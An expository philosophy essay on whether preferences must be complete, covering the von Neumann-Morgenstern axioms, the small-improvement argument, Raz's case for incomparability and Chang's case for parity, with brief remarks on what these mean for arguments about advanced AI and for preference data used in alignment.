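# Small improvements, value parity and the completeness axiom: can an artificial agent coherently hold incomplete preferences?

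## Preference orderings and the completeness axiom

Decision theory studies how an agent's choices ought to fit its beliefs and desires. The agent is usually a person, but it can also be a committee, a firm or a computer program. The standard theory assumes the completeness axiom, which says that for any two options, the agent either prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. Economists routinely rely on this axiom, as do some well-known arguments about how advanced artificial intelligence (AI) will behave. Many philosophers doubt it, because people sometimes face two very different options, such as two careers, and judge neither to be better, yet would not call them equally good.

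A preference, in this literature, always belongs to somebody. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) treats it as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "this agent prefers X to Y". The basic relation is "at least as preferred as", for which Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, uses the symbol ≿. An agent's preference ordering is its ranking of options by that relation. For any pair of options there are two yes-or-no questions, whether X ≿ Y and whether Y ≿ X, and so four possible combinations of answers:

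- X ≿ Y but not Y ≿ X: the agent strictly prefers X to Y (X ≻ Y).
- Y ≿ X but not X ≿ Y: the agent strictly prefers Y to X (Y ≻ X).
- Both: the agent is indifferent between them (X ∼ Y).
- Neither: the agent has a preferential gap between them (X ∥ Y).

Completeness strikes out the last line.

### The four axioms and the von Neumann-Morgenstern theorem

The best-known use of the axiom is in a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. It concerns preferences over lotteries, meaning options that yield various outcomes with known probabilities. (A sure thing counts as a lottery with one prize.) If XpY stands for a lottery that gives X with probability p and otherwise Y, the four axioms are:

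- Completeness: for all X and Y, X ≿ Y or Y ≿ X.
- Transitivity: if X ≿ Y and Y ≿ Z, then X ≿ Z.
- Independence: for every p strictly between 0 and 1, X ≿ Y if and only if XpZ ≿ YpZ.
- Continuity: if X ≻ Y ≻ Z, then there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that XpZ ≻ Y ≻ XqZ.

Completeness requires an agent to rank every pair of options. Transitivity requires that if it ranks A at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, it also ranks A at least as high as C. Independence means that mixing the same chance of a third option into two options does not change their ranking. Continuity means that a gamble between the best and worst of three options is ranked above getting the middle one for certain if the chance of the best is high enough, but not if it is low enough.

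All four have critics. The most famous trouble for independence comes from the French economist Maurice Allais. In the version that appears in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), someone draws one of a hundred numbered tickets. Many people would rather have $2,400 whatever the ticket than a gamble that pays nothing on ticket 1, $2,500 on tickets 2 to 34 and $2,400 on the rest. Now replace the prize on tickets 35 to 100 with nothing, in both options, and many people favour the gamble. The change was identical on both sides, so independence forbids the switch. Against continuity, Gustafsson describes someone who prefers two candy bars to one, and one to sudden death, but would not accept any chance of death, however small, for the sake of the second bar. (The encyclopedia's reply to examples of this sort is that the same people cross the street to pick up a ten-dollar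 bill.)

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved an equivalence about an agent's preferences over all lotteries on a finite set of outcomes. The preferences satisfy the four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u, which assigns a number to each outcome, such that X ≿ Y exactly when the expected utility of X is at least that of Y. The expected utility of a lottery is the sum, over its outcomes, of each outcome's probability times its utility. An agent with such preferences is an expected-utility maximiser, even if it never calculates expected utilities. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) checks the proof by computer in the Isabelle proof assistant, and *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) does so in Lean 4.

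The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the utility function with three holidays. A traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. To measure how strongly the traveller prefers Bangkok to Amsterdam, we offer a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam and adjust the chance of Cardiff until the traveller is indifferent between the lottery and Bangkok. If this happens at 3/4, and we set the utility of Amsterdam at 0 and that of Cardiff at 1, the lottery's expected utility is 1/4 × 0 + 3/4 × 1 = 3/4. The utility of Bangkok is therefore also 3/4.

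These utilities also determine the traveller's preferences between lotteries they have not yet been asked to compare. A fair coin toss between Bangkok and Amsterdam has an expected utility of 1/2 × 3/4 + 1/2 × 0 = 0.375. A lottery with a 40% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam has an expected utility of 0.4, so the traveller must prefer it. Independence allows us to replace Bangkok in the coin toss with the lottery that the traveller ranks equal to it, a 75% chance of Cardiff and otherwise Amsterdam. The coin toss then amounts to a 37.5% chance of Cardiff, which is worse than a 40% chance. The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, because only the relative distances between outcomes are meaningful. If Amsterdam is 1 and Cardiff is 5, Bangkok is 4, and the second lottery still has the higher expected utility, 2.6 compared with 2.5.

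This measurement works only if, at some chance of Cardiff, the traveller is exactly indifferent between Bangkok and the lottery. Without completeness, there may be no such chance. Gustafsson repeats an example from the mathematician Robert Aumann's *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). Someone prefers cocoa to a lottery between coffee and tea if coffee is very likely, and prefers the lottery if coffee is unlikely, but has a preferential gap over a range of probabilities in between. Suppose the traveller has such a gap between Bangkok and the lottery for every chance of Cardiff from 60% to 90%. Then no single utility for Bangkok correctly represents the traveller's preferences. A utility of 0.75, for instance, implies a strict preference for Bangkok over a 70% chance of Cardiff, which the traveller lacks.

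Of any two real numbers, one is at least as great as the other. So if each option can be assigned a real number such that the agent weakly prefers one option to another exactly when its number is at least as great, the agent's preferences are complete.

### Why having to choose does not show indifference

Whether completeness holds automatically depends on what a preference is. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preferences by choices and leaving mental states out of economics altogether. If preferences are just choices, or dispositions to choose, then completeness holds automatically wherever a choice is unavoidable, because an agent faced with two options has to do something, even if it only flips a coin, and what it does shows how it ranks them. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be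 a kind of judgement that explains the choice. An agent can pick something without having made any such judgement, so on this view an unavoidable choice does not guarantee completeness.

A small change to the options shows the difference. A sweetening of an option is a version that is certainly better in one respect the agent cares about and otherwise the same. A souring is a version that is certainly worse in one such respect and otherwise the same.

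Someone who cares about money will pick either of two pots that each hold ten one-dollar bills. If an eleventh bill is added to one pot, they will prefer that pot, and if a bill is removed from it instead, they will prefer the other. When someone is indifferent between two options, any improvement to either one, however slight, makes them prefer it.

Now let the options be a Fabergé egg (one of the jewelled eggs that the Fabergé workshop made for the Russian court) and the same person's long-lost wedding album. Again the person prefers neither. The person would certainly take the egg plus a dollar over the egg alone, but may still have no preference between the egg plus a dollar and the album. If so, the person was never indifferent between the egg and the album, because transitivity would then require them to prefer the egg plus a dollar to the album. Since they are not indifferent between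 the egg and the album and prefer neither, they have a preferential gap between the two.

Under the behavioural definition, which counts picking either way as indifference, the agent is indifferent between the album and the egg, and also between the album and the egg plus a dollar. But the agent prefers the egg plus a dollar to the egg. These preferences are complete but violate transitivity, so there is still no utility function that represents them.

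There is a gap when some improvements to one option fail to settle the choice, even though a big enough one, such as adding a million dollars to the egg, usually will. If adding a dollar doesn't settle the choice, that is enough to show a gap, provided that the person cares about a dollar. The evidence against a gap is weaker when a dollar does settle it, because ten cents might not have.

Gustafsson includes insensitivity to some sourings in his definition of a gap, for a practical reason. If we relabelled all of an expected-utility maximiser's indifferences as gaps, the agent would be no easier to exploit and would be equivalent to the original for every practical purpose. So unless gaps and indifference differ in their sensitivity to sourings, a dispute about completeness is a dispute about labels. He also makes the substantial assumption that the insensitivity runs both ways, so that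 if a gap persists when the egg is made slightly worse, it should also persist when the album is made slightly worse.

A gap also differs from a comparison that the agent hasn't yet made. For Gustafsson, a preference is a disposition to rank the options in a certain way if one were to compare them, so a gap exists only if the agent would rank neither option at least as high as the other on comparing them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses a looser notion of incompleteness and sorts cases by how they could be resolved. Sometimes there is exactly one way to complete the ranking, and the agent would find it with more reflection or information. Sometimes there are several ways, and nothing yet determines which the agent will arrive at. Sometimes there may be none, as when a person cannot say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant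 panda. Only the cases that remain after the agent has compared the options are gaps in Gustafsson's sense, and these are the cases that challenge the axiom.

Even theorists who use completeness are often not firmly committed to it. Li calls it an idealisation because real people find some options difficult to compare, but considers it useful for modelling. Many philosophers deny that rationality requires completeness. They think rationality constrains the judgements an agent has without requiring it to have a judgement about everything. A common compromise, which goes back to the philosopher Richard Jeffrey, is that preferences must be coherently extendible. An agent's preferences may have gaps, but it must be possible to fill them without violating transitivity or any other requirement.

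The distinction between picking and preferring already affects how developers train AI systems. Much of the data they use to align models with human values comes from people who compare two alternatives and say which they prefer. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that these people generally have to choose one and cannot say that the two are incomparable. The data therefore doesn't distinguish forced choices from real preferences.

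### Preference, goodness and the vocabulary of hard cases

A preference ordering ranks options by what an agent prefers, and a goodness ordering ranks them by how good they are. "She prefers the law to music" is about her preferences, whereas "a legal career would be better for her" may be true whatever she prefers. Logicians write both orderings with the same symbols and mostly give them the same formal properties, which makes them easy to confuse. An agent with no settled view of two options' merits may neither prefer one nor be indifferent between them, even though one is in fact better. An agent may also firmly prefer one option to another even when neither is better and they aren't equally good. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz, for example, analyses "better" as "rationally required to prefer". On his account, it is rationally permissible to prefer either option in some pairs, so two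 people could hold opposite and definite preferences without either making a mistake. We therefore need a further premise to infer what an agent's preferences are or ought to be from a claim about values.

Writers use the terms for failures of comparison inconsistently. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, some call two things incommensurable if no scale measures *how much* better one is, even when it is clear which is better. Others mean that neither is better and they are not equally good. James Griffin uses the word for cases where any amount of one value, however small, outweighs any amount of another, which is compatible with measuring both exactly. Joseph Raz uses "incommensurable" and "incomparable" interchangeably, while Ruth Chang distinguishes them.

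Chang's sense of "incomparable" is the most useful one for sorting out the dispute: two options are incomparable when no positive value relation of any kind holds between them. This leaves it open whether better, worse and equally good are the only such relations. Comparisons also need a respect in which to compare, which Chang calls a covering consideration. Two careers might be incomparable in the sense of purpose they bring and easily comparable in pay. (Where the consideration doesn't apply at all, as with the tastiness of the number four and the colour blue, nobody thinks anything of interest has failed.)

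A hard case is a pair of options where neither seems better and the two do not seem equally good. The term does not imply any particular explanation. The options may be incomparable, they may stand in some fourth relation, "better" may be too vague to settle the matter, or one option may be better but nobody can tell which.

The "only if" direction of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result is the important one for AI, because it means that no single utility function can represent an agent with even one preferential gap. The coherence argument that capable AI systems will end up as expected-utility maximisers therefore needs a reason to think that such systems will have complete preferences.

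## The small-improvement argument and Raz's case for incomparability

The choice between the egg and the wedding album is an example of the small-improvement argument, the best-known philosophical argument against completeness. An extra dollar did not settle the choice, so the person had not been indifferent. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz took such cases to show that some valuable options are incomparable.

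### From Savage to Raz

Leonard Savage, a founder of modern decision theory, had the central idea in 1954, when he remarked on the effect of slightly improving one of two options between which someone seems indifferent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Duncan Luce published a version of the argument in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

Ronald de Sousa then took it up in *The Good and the True* (1974). Raleigh (2023), in *The Argument From Small Improvement is a Red Herring*, quotes the key passage, in which a woman is torn between her virtue and $1,000. De Sousa tries to bring her to a clear preference by raising the sum to $1,500. She prefers $1,500 to $1,000, but she is as torn as before. If being torn is indifference, she ranks her virtue equal to both sums while preferring one sum to the other, which violates transitivity. De Sousa preferred to call the alternatives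 incomparable. Ruth Chang later proposed parity as a fourth way for alternatives to compare.

In Derek Parfit's version, a novelist and two poets compete for a literary prize. The Novelist is neither better nor worse than the First Poet, and the Second Poet is slightly better than the First. Parfit denied that the Second Poet must therefore be better than the Novelist. But he concluded that the First Poet and the Novelist are roughly comparable, which is weaker than saying that no comparison holds.

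Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, who also advanced the argument, distinguished moral dilemmas in which the same consideration supports both obligations equally from those in which different values support each side. Jean-Paul Sartre's pupil faced the second kind when he had to choose between joining the Free French Forces and staying with his mother. Such choices are painful, but pain or regret is poor evidence of incomparability, and the small-improvement argument doesn't depend on such feelings. James Griffin pointed out that someone who clearly prefers vanilla may still feel a loss on choosing two scoops of vanilla over one of chocolate, because more vanilla doesn't replace the chocolate.

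In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Raz describes a person who could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist. Neither career seems better, and they don't seem equally good, because slightly improving the legal career would not make it better than the musical one. Raz's mark of incommensurability generalises this example. As *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2024) presents it, two valuable options are incomparable if neither is better than the other and there could be a third option that is better than one of them but not better than the other.

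### The derivation, line by line

Let A be the legal career, B the musical career, and A+ the legal career with a slightly higher salary. In terms of preferences, the argument runs:

1. The agent does not prefer A to B and does not prefer B to A. (This is the hard case.)
2. The agent prefers A+ to A. (A+ is a sweetening of A.)
3. The agent does not prefer A+ to B. (The sweetening does not settle the choice.)
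4. If the agent prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B, then it prefers A+ to B. (**Transitivity enters here.**)
5. So it is not true that the agent both prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between A and B. (From 3 and 4.)
6. So the agent is not indifferent between A and B. (From 2 and 5.)
7. So the agent neither prefers A, nor prefers B, nor is indifferent. (From 1 and 6.)

The agent therefore has a preferential gap, and its preferences are incomplete.

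Line 4 combines a preference with an indifference, but it follows from the ordinary transitivity axiom. Suppose that A+ ≻ A and A ∼ B. Then A+ ≿ A and A ≿ B, so A+ ≿ B by transitivity. If B ≿ A+ also held, then A ≿ B and B ≿ A+ would give A ≿ A+, which contradicts A+ ≻ A. So A+ ≻ B.

Some versions of the argument leave out line 4 but are still committed to it. They suppose that A and B are equally good and replace B with A in line 3, which yields that A+ is not better than A and so contradicts line 2. As Raleigh points out, logic alone permits this substitution only if A and B are the same thing. Otherwise the substitution requires the substantive principle that equally good things are interchangeable in comparisons, and that principle entails line 4.

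Raz's own argument is about goodness, with "is better than" in place of "prefers" and "equally good" in place of "indifferent". He concludes that neither career is better and that they are not equally good. This establishes incomparability only if better, worse and equally good are the only positive relations that can hold between two options. Chang accepts his conclusion but denies this assumption. Others reply that "better" is merely vague in such cases.

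### Reasons and the will

If Raz is right, someone deciding whether to become a lawyer or a clarinettist will not discover which career is better by deliberating further, because there is no ranking to discover. Elson, in *What Does Incommensurability Tell Us About Agency?*, calls this hard incomparability, meaning that each of the three standard comparisons definitely fails and no other comparison holds. Raz also thought that language is sometimes too indeterminate to settle a comparison, but he treated that as a separate phenomenon.

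Raz holds that an agent can still choose rationally between incomparable options. The agent's reasons rule out any option that is worse than another available one. The options that remain are "rationally eligible", and the agent's will settles the choice among them. Elson imagines a town with five takeaway restaurants that are incomparable with one another, but each better than every other restaurant in town. The diner has reason to avoid the other restaurants, but no reason that settles which of the five to pick.

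Raz built a general account of human action on incomparability. He contrasted a rationalist conception, on which people typically do what they think the strongest reasons support, with a classical conception, on which they typically choose from several options that they consider eligible. Raz (1999) concluded in *Incommensurability and agency* that reasons alone cannot explain what people want. His account requires incomparability to be common, since a rationalist could treat a few cases as oddities. On Elson's reconstruction, Raz argues that it is common because only people's desires could plausibly supply enough additional reasons to rank the options that other reasons leave unranked, and desires do not provide reasons. Several incomparable options therefore normally remain. Someone who thinks that wanting to play the clarinet is itself a reason to become a clarinettist will reject this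 argument, even if they accept that the two careers would otherwise be incomparable.

Raz's critics also doubt that a choice between incomparable options can be justified. Chang thinks it cannot, while Boot (2008), in *Parity, incomparability and rationally justified choice*, considers it only incompletely justified, because the reasons for the chosen option do not outweigh the reasons for the other. They disagree with Raz about what a justified choice requires. A demanding standard requires the chosen option to be at least as good as every alternative, while a more permissive one requires only that no alternative be better. The two standards are equivalent if the ordering is complete, but with an incomplete ordering the lawyer's choice meets only the permissive one. That standard is sufficient for Raz's view.

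### Companionship and money

Raz also argued for incomparability without appealing to small improvements. Suppose a stranger offers someone a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. Most people would refuse, and would resent the suggestion that they might accept. Yet many people take a better-paid job far away, at some cost to their relationships, and nobody is indignant. Raz argues that the direct exchange has a symbolic meaning that the job does not. Refusing the money expresses a proper regard for companionship, and part of that regard is the judgement that companionship and money are incomparable. People who lack this judgement may have fulfilling lives, but they are not capable of companionship. Philosophers call this constitutive incommensurability, because the refusal to compare partly constitutes the relationship.

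In *Against Constitutive Incommensurability or Buying and Selling Friends*, Chang (2001) finds two reasons in Raz to deny that the refusal expresses a belief that companionship is worth more than money. First, someone who thought a friendship better than money should be glad to buy one, but people refuse to do that too. Second, if companionship were simply better, those who give it up for money would be acting against reason. Raz thinks they make no mistake, and that their lives are poorer in one way and richer in another.

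Chang finds neither answer convincing. Friends can surely believe that a friendship is worth more than a dollar, or a box of Cracker Jacks, without ceasing to be friends. Someone who forms a view for the first time on whether friendship and money are comparable doesn't thereby discover that they never had any friends. Incomparability is also symmetric, so it is hard to see how believing that friendship and money are incomparable could express a higher regard for friendship. Chang suspects a confusion with the everyday sense of "incomparable", in which an incomparable performance is one that is far better than the others.

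She also argues that people may be unwilling to buy friends because friendship isn't something one can buy. If God offered a lonely yacht owner a shared history with a friend in exchange for the yacht, the owner might well accept, and should.

Chang's most general objection is that Raz ties incomparability to social convention. On Raz's account, the conventions of friendship determine which beliefs a friend must have, so friendship and money are incomparable for people who take part in those conventions but may be comparable for others. There is no neutral standpoint from which to ask whether they are really comparable. Chang regards this as much weaker than what philosophers usually mean by incomparability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy leaves open how serious the problem is.

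This is more serious for a theory of value than for a theory of preference, since people inside a convention could unsurprisingly have a gap in their preferences that people outside it lack. But a refusal to trade is weak evidence of such a gap. Raz himself describes a ranking that would explain the refusal. Avoiding a direct exchange of friendship for cash comes first, having the friendship second, and having the money third. An agent with this ranking would refuse to sell or buy a friendship, although its preferences over these outcomes are complete. Raz replies that the ranking fits people's choices but misrepresents how they value the options. If so, their choices alone can't show that he is right.

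An agent might also refuse every sum because it ranks any amount of friendship above any amount of money. This strict preference may conflict with the continuity axiom, if the agent would give up any sum for even a tiny chance of a friend, but it does not conflict with completeness.

Elizabeth Anderson has a different argument for constitutive incommensurability. She holds that a comparison with no practical point has no truth value, and that many comparisons have no practical point. She thinks it would be foolish and boring to rank all works of art by their intrinsic merit. Someone who could save their dying mother only by giving up a friendship would, on her view, ask what they owe to each person and would not try to compare their overall value. Chang answers that a comparison that seems pointless in the abstract can become useful. For example, the judge of a youth art contest may have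 to compare a piece of doggerel with some subway graffiti. Even if Anderson is right, her conclusion differs from Raz's. Raz holds that it is false that either option is better and false that they are equal. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that, on Anderson's account, such claims are neither true nor false.

### Keeping completeness and rejecting transitivity

The small-improvement argument is more general than these arguments about friendship, but it needs line 4. Raleigh shows that someone who would rather keep completeness than transitivity can reverse the argument by keeping lines 1 to 3 and assuming completeness in place of line 4. The agent prefers neither A nor B, so by completeness it must be indifferent between them. It also prefers A+ to A but does not prefer A+ to B, so line 4 is false and the agent's preferences are not transitive.

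Both derivations are valid, so we cannot accept the hard case, transitivity and completeness together. But the derivations don't show which of the three to reject. We could even reject the hard case, as the philosopher Donald Regan did. He argued that a fully rational agent would never have the preferences in lines 1 to 3 and should instead be uncertain how the options compare. Raleigh concludes that the small-improvement argument is a distraction, because what we should reject depends on the independent arguments for and against the two axioms.

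There is some reason to give up completeness first. In Raz's example, the two careers do not seem equally good. When Raleigh runs the argument backwards, the agent's indifference follows only from the completeness axiom. If indifference is a judgement that two options match, and not just the absence of a preference, then anyone who accepts the reversed argument must attribute to the agent a judgement that it doesn't appear to make. Giving up completeness avoids this. However, this reason supports a gap in the agent's preferences without appealing to the raise in the lawyer's salary, so it partly supports Raleigh's complaint. The raise makes it harder to dismiss the gap as a loose description of indifference, but only for people who already accept transitivity.

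The usual counterexamples to transitivity don't obviously help the defender of completeness either. Many involve a long series of small steps that add up to a large difference. If the steps are too small to notice, indifference could plausibly fail to be transitive. But the person choosing a career notices the extra $1,000 in salary and prefers the better-paid legal job to the original one. So they don't lack a preference between that job and the musical career because they failed to notice the improvement.

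Other critics of transitivity, such as Larry Temkin, argue that different features of an option matter in different comparisons. The value of a meal, for example, might depend partly on which other meals were possible. If value depends on the alternatives, A+ could be better than A without being better than everything that A equals. Handfield, in *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, denies that Temkin's view has this consequence.

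Defenders of transitivity often appeal to money pumps, series of choices that leave an agent with something worse, by its own preferences, than what it could have kept. Raleigh reports an apparent asymmetry, pointed out by Gustafsson, that seems to favour transitivity. A money pump against intransitive preferences is meant to show that the agent must trade its way to a loss, whereas one against incomplete preferences shows at most that the agent may do so. But the money-pump arguments for transitivity assume completeness, so we cannot use them to decide which of the two to keep when we have to give one up.

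Raleigh has a weak intuition that transitivity is more central to rational choice than completeness. Aumann thought completeness was perhaps the most questionable axiom of utility theory, and found it hard to accept even as an ideal. These considered opinions are not proofs, but they fit the hard cases, in which the agent seems to lack a ranking.

### Do the premises conflict?

Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza raised a different problem in *Conflicting Reasons in the Small-Improvement Argument* (2010). The argument's two main premises are that a rational agent may have the preferences in lines 1 to 3 and that rationality requires the transitivity in line 4. They claimed that these premises conflict and that nobody should therefore accept both.

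Lines 1 to 3 of the derivation leave open whether the agent is indifferent between A and B. If it is, line 4 implies that it is irrational. So if we find the pattern in lines 1 to 3 reasonable whether or not the agent is indifferent, we have a reason to doubt line 4. The more confident we are in line 4, the more we should want to know whether the agent is indifferent before we call it rational.

In *The Small-Improvement Argument Rescued* (2011), Erik Carlson replied that modifying one of the premises avoids the conflict. The argument needs only the modest claim that some possible agent with the preferences in lines 1 to 3 is rational. Such an agent complies with line 4 as long as it isn't indifferent between A and B, so the claim is consistent with transitivity. But it doesn't persuade a committed defender of completeness, who will deny that any such agent is rational.

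### Small amendments of other kinds

An improvement is only one way to test for indifference. van Hees and colleagues consider three kinds of small amendment, each of which needs its own form of transitivity:

- If A+ is slightly better than A but not better than B, the argument needs the principle in line 4, which carries a preference across an indifference.
- If A− is slightly worse than A but B is not better than A−, the argument needs the mirror-image principle: if B is equal to A, and A is better than A−, then B is better than A−.
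- If a variant of A is exactly as good as A, but it is better or worse than B while A is neither, the argument needs the principle that equality is transitive.

Their example of an equally good variant involves a music lover who has no strict preference between a 1966 Bayreuth performance of *Tristan und Isolde* and Bob Dylan's first Amsterdam concert of 2009. She is indifferent between Dylan's first and second concerts, but prefers the second to the opera because of one song. If indifference is transitive, she cannot be indifferent between the first concert and the opera.

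Van Hees and colleagues also show that a principle weaker than transitivity, Suzumura consistency, is enough to prove that there is a gap somewhere. It forbids any chain of "at least as preferred as" that leads from an option back to itself and includes a strict preference. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between B and each of them. Then A+ ≻ A, A ≿ B and B ≿ A+, which is a forbidden chain. So the agent must have a gap between B and at least one of the two legal careers, though we can't tell which. This makes Raleigh's reversal harder to defend, because someone who keeps completeness in a hard case must reject Suzumura consistency as well as transitivity.

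But they can still keep acyclicity, which forbids only cycles made up entirely of strict preferences. The agent that prefers A+ to A and is indifferent between B and each of them has no such cycle. Its preferences are complete, and it has a best choice among all three options, since A+ is at least as preferred as both of the others. Van Hees and colleagues therefore deny that small improvements alone establish incompleteness.

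They add that such an agent may be open to exploitation, since it could swap A+ for B and then B for A, ending up with a worse legal career without ever choosing an option it likes less than the one it holds. They suggest that hard cases may therefore threaten rational choice only if preferences are complete, because Suzumura consistency rules out money pumps. This inference is too quick, because Suzumura consistency rules out cycles of preference and indifference, but an agent with preference gaps between B and both legal careers can still make the same two swaps if it treats each gap as permission to choose either option.

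## Chang's case for parity

Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it shows incomparability. She rejects the further assumption Raz needs, which she calls the trichotomy thesis, that if two items are comparable, then one is better than the other or they are equally good. She thinks many hard cases are examples of a fourth relation, parity. Two options are on a par when they are comparable, but neither is better and they are not equally good.

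### The trichotomy thesis

Most of Raz's opponents accept the thesis too. Those who attribute hard cases to our ignorance assume that one of the three standard relations holds but we don't know which. Those who attribute them to vague language assume that it is unsettled which of the three holds.

If "incomparable" simply meant "neither better, nor worse, nor equally good", the thesis would be true by definition. Chang asks us to imagine a philosopher who recognises only "better" and "worse" and therefore calls two equally good things incomparable. This philosopher seems to have overlooked a relation, so we must have a notion of comparability that doesn't depend on a fixed list of relations. Chang provides one by defining comparability in terms of positive value relations. A positive relation, such as "better than", describes how two items are related, while a negative one, such as "not worse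 than", describes only how they are not.

The thesis is attractive because it holds for length and weight. One stick is longer than another, shorter, or the same length. But Chang (2017), in *Hard Choices*, sees no reason to expect values to behave like lengths, since values differ in quality as well as quantity. This removes one reason to believe that there are exactly three relations, but an argument for a fourth is still needed.

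She argues for the fourth relation by elimination, beginning with a version of the small-improvement argument that doesn't rest on a judgement about any particular pair. She assumes that adding one dollar of salary can never take a career from being worse than a very different one to being better than it. We can start with a legal career so well paid that it is better than the musical career, and cut the salary a dollar at a time until it is worse. Since no single dollar takes us from better to worse, at least one legal career along the way is neither. It can't be equally good either. If it were, fifty cents less would make it worse than the musical career and fifty cents more would make it better, so a difference of one dollar would take it from worse to better, which the assumption rules out. So none of the three standard relations holds between that legal career and the musical one.

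### The chaining argument

Chang still has to show that some pairs of this kind are comparable. Her example is the creativity of Mozart and Michelangelo, and she supposes that neither is more creative and that they are not equally creative. Now imagine a sculptor who is just like Michelangelo but slightly worse in one respect that matters to creativity, then another who is slightly worse again, and so on down to Talentlessi, a very bad sculptor. The argument climbs back up this series:

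1. Mozart is comparable with Talentlessi, because Mozart is clearly more creative.
2. A series of sculptors connects Talentlessi to Michelangelo, and each differs from the next by a small amount in a single respect.
3. If Mozart is comparable with one sculptor in the series, he is comparable with the next.
4. So Mozart is comparable with Michelangelo. (From 1 and 2, by applying 3 repeatedly.)
5. None of the three standard relations holds between Mozart and Michelangelo.
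6. So a fourth relation holds between them. (From 4 and 5.)

In line 3, Chang applies what she calls the small unidimensional difference principle, according to which a small difference in one respect cannot make two very different items incomparable if they were comparable before. She finds it hard to believe that a tiny change to a career in hang gliding could make it incomparable with a career in corporate law. Chang doesn't assume that comparability is transitive. If she did, she wouldn't need the sculptors in between, because the comparability of Mozart and Michelangelo would follow from Talentlessi's comparability with both.

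Chang admits that the principle has exceptions. Suppose we cannot weigh one person's well-being against another's, so that one outcome is better than another only if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. An outcome that gives two people 10 and 9 units of well-being is then incomparable with one that gives them 9 and 10. But raising the first person's well-being in the second outcome from 9 to 10 makes that outcome better, so a small change in one respect can make incomparable outcomes comparable. Chang therefore restricts the principle to cases where we can balance the relevant respects against each other. She also excludes any series in which small changes eventually bring in a new consideration. For example, a lawyer whose salary rises by small steps from $82,000 to $515,600 at some point joins the upper class, which may matter in its own right.

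Boot argues that even the restricted principle fails. Suppose one career scores 10 for salary and 5 for working environment, and another scores 5 and 10. The chain might start from a career that scores 1 and 5, which is worse than the second career in both respects, so we can rank those two without weighing. Once the salary passes 5, each career is better in one respect and we have to weigh salary against environment. Someone who thinks these values cannot be weighed has a principled reason to say that the careers stop being comparable there. Talentlessi, too, may be worse than Mozart in every respect.

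Chang could start instead from a career that already pays slightly more than the second one. Boot answers that we can ignore an advantage of a few cents, and that ignoring a small advantage doesn't show that we could weigh a large one. Chang restricts the principle to cases where we can balance the relevant respects. This doesn't remove the difficulty, because we then have to establish that we can balance them before we use the chain, and this is much of what Raz denies.

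### Is the chain a heap paradox?

The chain also resembles a sorites, or heap paradox, named after the version about how many grains of sand make a heap. In another version, someone with £1 is not rich, and one more pound never makes a person rich, so someone with a million pounds is not rich. This argument fails because "rich" is vague.

Chang recognizes the chain's resemblance to a sorites. She points out that ordinary mathematical induction has the same form and is sound, so the chain is a sorites only if its seeming validity comes from a vague term. She also suggests that "comparable" may not be vague, since things cannot be more or less comparable as people can be more or less bald, though she isn't sure that this settles the matter. She puts more weight on a difference between borderline cases and hard cases. If we must classify a borderline bald man as bald or not bald, we may as well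 toss a coin, but we can't appropriately settle a hard case that way, such as whether Mozart was more creative than Michelangelo.

Elson (2014), in *Heaps and Chains*, grants this last argument but replies that incomparability could still be vague further down the chain. Suppose that Mozart and Michelangelo are definitely incomparable, but that incomparability has borderline cases. Then for some sculptors further down, it would be unsettled whether they are worse than Mozart or incomparable with him. In the same way, a millionaire is definitely rich although no particular pound makes a person rich. Chang's coin-toss test is about Michelangelo, who is not a borderline case on this view, so it can't rule out borderline cases elsewhere in the chain. This vagueness would also explain why her principle seems so compelling, just as the vagueness of "rich" explains why it seems that one pound never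 makes a person rich.

If the edge is instead sharp, one small improvement ends comparability with Mozart, and the principle is false. A defender of sharp incomparability will therefore reject line 3. If Chang could persuade this opponent to accept it, she would already have won the dispute without the chain.

Elson doesn't claim to have disproved parity, or even to have shown that the chain is definitely a sorites. We know that the argument about the rich has gone wrong because a millionaire is obviously rich, whereas it is not obvious that Mozart and Michelangelo are incomparable. But his objection still weakens the chaining argument, which was meant to persuade people who believe in incomparability. They have a good explanation of why its main premise only seems true, so the argument gives them little reason to change their minds.

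### Parity and rough equality

Parity is easy to confuse with rough equality, a term with at least three meanings. In everyday use, two things are roughly equal if they are exactly equal or one is slightly better. This meaning is compatible with the trichotomy thesis and can't explain hard cases, in which neither option is even slightly better.

Parity differs from the rough comparability that Derek Parfit saw between the First Poet and the Novelist. Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, explains that Parfit thought we could compare two poets more precisely than a poet and a historian. On her reading, he gives each standard relation a precise and a rough version: precisely better, precisely worse, exactly equal, roughly better, roughly worse and roughly equal. These are still only three kinds of relation. Chang adds parity as a fourth kind, and she doesn't think imprecision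 defines it. James Griffin also wrote of rough equality, but Chang associates his idea with indeterminacy, on which it is neither true nor false that any of the standard relations holds. But if two options are on a par, it is definitely true that they are on a par and definitely false that one is better.

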